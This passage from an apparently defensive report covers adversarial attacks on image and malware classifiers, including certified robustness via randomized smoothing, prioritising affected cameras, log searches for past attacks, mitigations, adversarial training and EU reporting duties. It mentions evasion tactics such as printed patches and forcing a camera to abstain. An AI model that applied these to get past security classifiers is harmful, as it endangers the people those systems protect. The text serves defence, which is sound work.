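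Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p_B is an upper bound on the share for any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With two labels, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, we get R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because the clouds of noisy copies around the original input and a slightly shifted one mostly overlap. The share of copies with the leading label can therefore fall only by a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues worked out the largest possible fall, which occurs when the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. If more than half of the copies keep the label even in that worst case, the system's answer can't change.

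A certificate therefore holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no amount of testing can guarantee. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Certified radius (L2) | Correct label with a certificate | Correct label on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### What the bound leaves out

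These certified radii are small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8 of 255 levels gives a perturbation of L2 size about 12.2. A radius of 0.64 is about a nineteenth of that, and allows a change of less than half a level per value if spread evenly over the picture. *Laundering AI Authority* also states that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations that people can't see.

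A printed patch is much further outside the bound. If it covers 5% of such a picture and changes the values there by 0.5 on average, its L2 size is at least 43. Researchers have developed certificates for other measures of size and for some geometric changes. But according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), these still don't cover every way of altering a picture.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed system, so it doesn't cover a camera that runs the same network once per frame without smoothing. To gain the guarantee, the vendor would have to add smoothing to the camera and probably retrain the network on noisy pictures so that it can still recognise them.

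Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 copies and certified a correct label for 56.08% of pictures, but at a radius of only 0.14. They also propose a check that takes less computing, with one run of the network plus 50 to choose the label. It sets an average limit, 5% in their main test, on how often the system approves an input whose label an attacker has changed. The average is over all future inputs and isn't guaranteed for any particular label or group, so an attacker who concentrates on one kind of picture might succeed more often.

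Even the full method estimates the shares p_A and p_B from a sample, so a certificate can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues limited this risk to 0.1% per certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without this uncertainty, describes even that risk as too high for uses where security must be absolute. For a door camera, the small radius is probably the more serious limitation, since an intruder is more likely to wear a printed pattern than to benefit from a statistical error.

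A smoothed system also abstains when no label is clearly ahead. With 100 noisy copies of each picture, it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and with 10,000 copies on 1%. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving the input close to the boundary between two labels. If a door camera treats an abstention as "nobody there", an intruder can get past it without causing a wrong label. The operator has to decide what the camera does when it abstains, such as alerting a guard, and test that response too.

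Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the lack of a certificate doesn't prove an input is vulnerable, so a team shouldn't mark an instance "affected" for that reason alone. If an instance uses smoothing, the team should record the radius, how the size of a change is measured, and the share of test inputs with a certificate. It should still test with patches and other changes outside the radius before giving a verdict.

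## What should be done with the affected instances?

After testing, an organisation knows which instances are affected and which nobody could test. Spring and colleagues distinguish fixes, which remove the flaw or retire the system, from mitigations, which only reduce the flaw's impact, for example by filtering input. Retraining a classifier and testing it again can take weeks, so an organisation usually needs mitigations first and has to decide where to start.

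### Which instances come first

A simple way to rank instances is to estimate the yearly loss from each one:

expected loss = attempts per year × attack success rate × cost of one wrong label

The number of attempts depends mainly on who can supply input, which the inventory already records. The estimates for four of the company's 640 instances might look like this. All the figures are invented.

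| Instance | Attempts per year | Success rate | Cost of one error | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service that checks identity documents | 200 | 50% (untested, assumed) | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Entrance camera | 2 | 80% | $20,000 | $32,000 |
| Server that sorts product photographs | 500 | 90% | $5 | $2,250 |
| Storeroom camera | 0.05 | 80% | $20,000 | $800 |

Such estimates are rough, but instances often differ enough that the order holds anyway. The hosted service would still come first if the company had overestimated the number of attempts on it by a factor of nine. Untested instances need an assumed success rate. If the service's rate were set to zero, for example, it would drop to the bottom of the list. An instance whose error could injure somebody belongs at the top, regardless of the calculation.

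The company should apply mitigations in this order but organize repairs by model, because one new weights file can repair all 400 cameras, including those in storerooms.

### Has anybody already used the flaw?

The company should also search its stored inputs for earlier attacks, but first it has to stop its systems from deleting them. If the cameras overwrite their recordings after 30 days, the company loses the oldest remaining day of footage with each day it waits.

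The easiest search is for exact copies of known adversarial files, using their digests. If the attacker added the same perturbation to many different pictures, the team can also search for that perturbation. For each picture, the team subtracts the average brightness, multiplies every pixel by the perturbation's value at that position, and adds up the results. If the perturbation adds or subtracts 0.01 at each of 10,000 pixels, in no regular order, it raises an altered picture's sum by 1.0. An ordinary picture's sum is typically within 0.2 of zero if its pixels typically differ from their average by 0.2. Assuming the sums follow a normal distribution, a search with a cut-off of 0.8 would find about 84% of the altered pictures and wrongly flag about 32 in a million ordinary ones.

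This doesn't work if the attacker computed a new perturbation for each picture. In that case, the team can run the stored pictures through an unrelated classifier and check those that the two classifiers label differently. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time may disagree on 95,000 of a million ordinary pictures. That is too many to check by hand, so the team should begin with confident disagreements that would have helped an attacker, such as a picture in which the camera's classifier detected no one and the other detected a person with near certainty.

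The stored copy of an input may differ from what the classifier received. If the server compressed pictures before storing them, the compression may have removed the perturbation, and the affected model may now label the copy correctly. A mismatch between the logged label and the label from a second run is therefore also worth investigating.

If the search finds an attack, the company has to review the decisions based on the wrong labels, such as accounts opened with altered documents. If it finds nothing, the company should note how far back the records go and which instances store no inputs.

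### Measures to take before a repair is ready

| Measure | Example | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Second independent check | A motion sensor beside the door camera | More equipment and more false alarms |
| Human review | An employee looks at each identity document | Slow and expensive; people can't judge a program file by looking at it |
| Stricter threshold | The camera reports a person at 0.5 instead of 0.8 | More false alarms; a stronger attack still works |
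| Restricted input | Only registered customers can upload pictures, up to a daily limit | Inconvenient for honest users; doesn't stop someone who has the weights |
| Withdrawal from service | A PIN replaces face recognition | The organisation loses whatever the classifier was doing well |

"Stricter" means a lower threshold for a camera that looks for intruders, but a higher one for a face lock, which should accept fewer people. Lowering the door camera's threshold to 0.5 would catch the altered picture from the earlier example, which scored 0.6. If the change also raised false alarms from one to four per camera per week, the 400 cameras would produce 1,600 false alarms a week, and guards might start to ignore them.

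Human review often takes too long to cover every input. If an upload service receives 10,000 pictures a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, the work takes almost 56 hours a day. Reviewing only the pictures with uncertain scores would take much less time, but a capable attacker aims for a wrong label with high confidence, so the attacker's pictures would never reach a reviewer. It is better to select pictures by the consequences of a wrong label, for example by reviewing every picture that would unlock a payment.

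Limiting queries slows down an attacker who relies on them. If each account can upload 100 pictures a day, an attack that needs 5,000 queries takes 50 days from one account but only one day from 50 accounts, so the service should also watch for similar pictures from different accounts.

Withdrawing an affected classifier is the safest choice if something else can do its job. But a malware classifier that misses altered malicious files still stops many ordinary ones, so switching it off without a replacement would probably make the organisation less safe.

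### Adversarial training

In 2020, CERT/CC called adversarial training the only well-tested defence for a model that has to accept input from attackers, and added that it makes attacks harder without guaranteeing safety. Mądry and colleagues described it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the outer part is the developer's problem of finding the weights θ that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, the developer alters each picture in a training batch with a few steps of projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and repeats this with the next batch. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

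A small example shows why this training works and why it has a drawback. Suppose a classifier with two labels can use either a single visible feature or 400 faint ones. The visible feature is +1 or −1 and indicates the correct label in 90% of pictures. Each faint feature averages 0.01 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their sum averages 4 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 2, so it indicates the correct label in 97.7% of pictures. Ordinary training therefore favours the faint features.

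If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.02, the visible feature still indicates the right class 90% of the time, because 0.02 is too little to turn +1 into −1. But each faint feature now leans towards the wrong class by 0.01, and their sum indicates the right class in only 2.3% of pictures. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier rely on the visible feature. This makes it much harder to fool, but lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 97.7% to 90%.

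Developers who train a classifier with a method called TRADES can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. Talluri describes the method as splitting the loss into a clean part and an adversarial part, and developers set the weight of each. Talluri also cites later work showing that TRADES can mask gradients under some settings, so a model trained this way still needs to be tested with attacks that don't rely on its gradients.

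### How robust are the best models now?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 defended models in the RobustBench ranking with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each of three collections of photographs as of July 2026. The last column gives the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures for all ranked models in that category, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

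| Collection and largest change per pixel value | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under AutoAttack | Average loss on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels), 8 of 255 levels | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels), 8 of 255 levels | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels), 4 of 255 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

These results correspond to attack success rates of about 20% for CIFAR-10, 40% for CIFAR-100 and 21% for ImageNet. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the same design and used a related design instead. The average loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points when only exact matches are included. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so better ones may exist outside it.

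The best defended models withstand attacks far better than ordinarily trained ones. In a version of its ranking from late 2020, RobustBench listed an ordinary model with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.00% under attack. The best defended model at that time reached 65.87% under attack, compared with 44% for the model by Mądry and colleagues. Over almost four more years, the best accuracy under attack rose by less than ten points.

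More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolated from 238 training runs and predicted that existing methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness on CIFAR-10. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that progress depends on better methods.

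Whether an organisation should accept the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks occur and how much they cost. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, k the cost of an error under attack relative to an ordinary error, B the accuracy gained under attack and C the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs. Switching to the robust model pays if

q · k · B > (1 − q) · C

The ranked CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison average 53.4% accuracy under attack and lose 7.6 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. If all errors are equally harmful and an ordinary model gets every altered picture wrong, switching to a robust model is worthwhile only if attackers have altered more than about 12% of inputs. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, one altered input in 700 is enough. A robust model therefore makes more sense for a face lock than for a server that sorts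 product photographs.

These figures also apply only to small changes. Spring and colleagues point out that someone who can write to a file can usually change all of it, so a limit on the change is realistic only if something enforces it, such as a guard who would notice an odd picture. A malware classifier needs training on files with added content, and a classifier for camera images needs training on printed patches. Robustness to changes of 8 levels per pixel value is weak evidence that a classifier will withstand either kind of change.

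### Filters, feature removal and retraining

The easiest repair is to block the known adversarial input, but most of its close variants will still work. In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, the best perturbation lowers the score by 1.0, but a drop of just over 0.8 is enough to flip the label. The attacker can therefore move up to 999 pixels in the wrong direction and still succeed, which allows more than 10^1,400 different patterns. A filter that recognises one file by its digest stops only that file, and a classifier that has learned the correct label for one pattern may still fail on others.

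A filter that transforms every input, for example by compressing or blurring it, covers more variants. It is quick to install and doesn't require retraining, so it can serve as a temporary measure. However, it only works against attackers who don't know about it. Replacing one filter with another may not help much, because Wang and colleagues found that inputs made to get past one such filter usually got past others in front of the same classifier.

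Removing the features that an attacker exploits addresses the cause more directly. This is fairly easy when engineers chose the features, and Cylance's vendor removed some of those that were easiest to manipulate. An image network learns its own features, and nobody has a complete list of them, so *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) uses a method that doesn't need one. After adversarial training, it adds a step inside the network that replaces any feature value close to that feature's average with the average. These small variations carry little information about ordinary pictures, but an attacker can combine many of them to cause an error.

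All three models in the table of current results use this method. Its developers also tested it with an attack that avoids changes the added step would remove. This attack did more damage than the standard one, but the method still improved robustness significantly. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test used a small network and the adaptive attacks developers run on their own defenses have often been too weak.

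Retraining from new random weights on the same data is a poor repair by itself. The new model will probably classify many of the old adversarial inputs correctly, because they were computed for different weights, but it will tend to learn the same fragile features. It could therefore pass a test on the old inputs and still be just as easy to fool with a new attack.

### Running different models side by side

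A second classifier helps if it gets different inputs wrong. If an alarm sounds when either classifier detects an intruder, the chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both err) = P(A errs) × P(B errs, given that A errs)

Suppose an attack fools the first classifier 90% of the time. Under AutoAttack, an average of 7.2% of the inputs that fooled one of Mamede and colleagues' deepfake detectors also fooled another. At that rate, about 6.5% of attacks would get past both classifiers. If the second classifier shares the first one's backbone and errs on 98% of the inputs that fool the first, 88% get past both, and the second classifier is almost useless. In either case, two classifiers that each raise a false alarm on 2% of ordinary pictures will together raise false alarms on up to 4%.

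The gain is smaller if the attacker has both models. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each have 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, with signs unrelated between the two, and each gives a score of 0.8. Fooling one of them takes a change of 0.008 per pixel. To fool both, the attacker changes the 5,000 pixels where the signs agree by 0.016 each, which is only about four of 256 grey levels. If the signs agree for 65% of the pixels, 0.0123 is enough. In this example, adding a second model at most doubles the change needed per pixel, and the increase is smaller if the models are similar.

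Choosing one of several models at random for each input doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that one adversarial input may work on all of them if they are sensitive to the same changes, as adversarially trained classifiers tend to be. They recommend that developers explicitly aim for models with different weaknesses.

Different product names or network designs don't guarantee such diversity. Deepfake detectors with the same kind of pretraining were easier to fool with inputs made to attack each other, even though most pairs had different designs. The example company's six server models all descend from the affected one, so none is a good second check for the cameras. Before buying a second classifier, the company should ask about its backbone and training data, then attack each classifier and test the resulting inputs on the other.

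One promising combination is an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, inputs made on one rarely fooled the other when the perturbations were small. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at a perturbation size of 8 of 255 levels, a hybrid of this kind, MixedNUTS, lost the least ordinary accuracy, scoring 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. A check that doesn't use the picture, such as a badge reader, is even more independent.

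### Confirming that the repair works

The team should test the repaired version with a new attack adapted to the vendor's changes, because replaying the old inputs shows only whether those inputs still work. The team needs to use the same number of inputs as in the first test, and the same limit on how much each input can be altered, so that the results can be compared.

The quantised version for the 150 small devices needs its own test, as does each of the six fine-tuned models. Replacing the parent's file doesn't change the fine-tuned models, so their developers have to start again from the repaired parent or repair each model separately. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures may undo some of the robustness the parent gained.

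The repaired model will make some new errors on ordinary inputs, and comparing overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose the team runs 10,000 ordinary pictures through both versions. The new version gets 120 wrong that the old one got right, and 80 right that the old one got wrong, so overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. The drop is probably real, because if the two versions were equally good, each of the 200 changed results would be as likely to be an improvement as a new error, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time.

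The team should then look at the 120 pictures. If 50 of them show people in dark clothing at night, the repair has created a new way to get past the camera without any perturbation. The company could keep the old model running beside the new one at night until the vendor fixes this.

Finally, the company has to count the instances that haven't received the repair. A week after the update, the device management system might show this:

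| Cameras | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report the new digest | 372 | Fixed, if the fresh attack on this version found nothing |
| Report the old digest | 19 | Affected |
| Haven't reported since the update | 9 | Treat as affected |

The incident stays open for the last 28 cameras, and their interim measures stay in place. The company should also delete the old file from installers, backups and the model registry, or mark it as unsafe, because a technician resetting a camera could otherwise reinstall it. For products it bought, the company should check every edition separately, since Cylance's home edition was reportedly still vulnerable after the vendor announced a complete fix.

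### Duties to correct and report in the European Union

The two most relevant EU laws are the AI Act, which has special rules for high-risk AI systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products in general. As of December 2026, manufacturers must already report some flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

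| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers and, in part, open-source software stewards | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Meet the remaining product rules (Cyber Resilience Act) | Mainly manufacturers | From 11 December 2027 |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules (AI Act, Article 20) | Providers | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification; from 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components |
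| Report serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until the high-risk rules apply |

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers report once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), open-source software stewards have the same duty to the extent that they are involved in developing a product.

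According to the definition ComplexDiscovery cites, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A researcher's demonstration like the one against Cylance wouldn't normally qualify, but an altered file from a real attack could. A manufacturer that searches its stored inputs can therefore trigger the 24-hour deadline, so its legal staff should know about the search before it begins.

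The Commission and ENISA describe a reporting duty that falls on manufacturers, although *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a page from Ireland's cybersecurity agency, NCSC Ireland, states that "all entities" must now report. A company that only uses cameras isn't their manufacturer, but it should tell the vendor what it has found, because the vendor may have to report it. If the company also sells the cameras under its own name, it probably has the duty itself.

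*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the AI Act's dates. It postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties for those systems, including Article 15, which requires protection against adversarial inputs where appropriate. Once Article 15 applies, a high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its EU declaration of conformity covers them.

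Under the European Commission's *Article 20* text, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must act immediately and inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause with whoever reported it. A vendor that repaired only new copies of an affected classifier and told nobody would not meet this standard.

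Article 73 of the EU AI Act has no starting date of its own, and the amendment kept the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 for such provisions (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The law firm Jones Walker gives its reporting deadlines as two to fifteen days, depending on the severity and type of incident. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists the Commission's guidance on the article as a draft.

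If a high-risk system is on the market before these rules start to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that repairs an older classifier after the rules start to apply will therefore have to consider whether the repair is a significant design change. Replacing the weights with those of a retrained model of the same design might not count, while adding a second model and a new decision rule more plausibly could.
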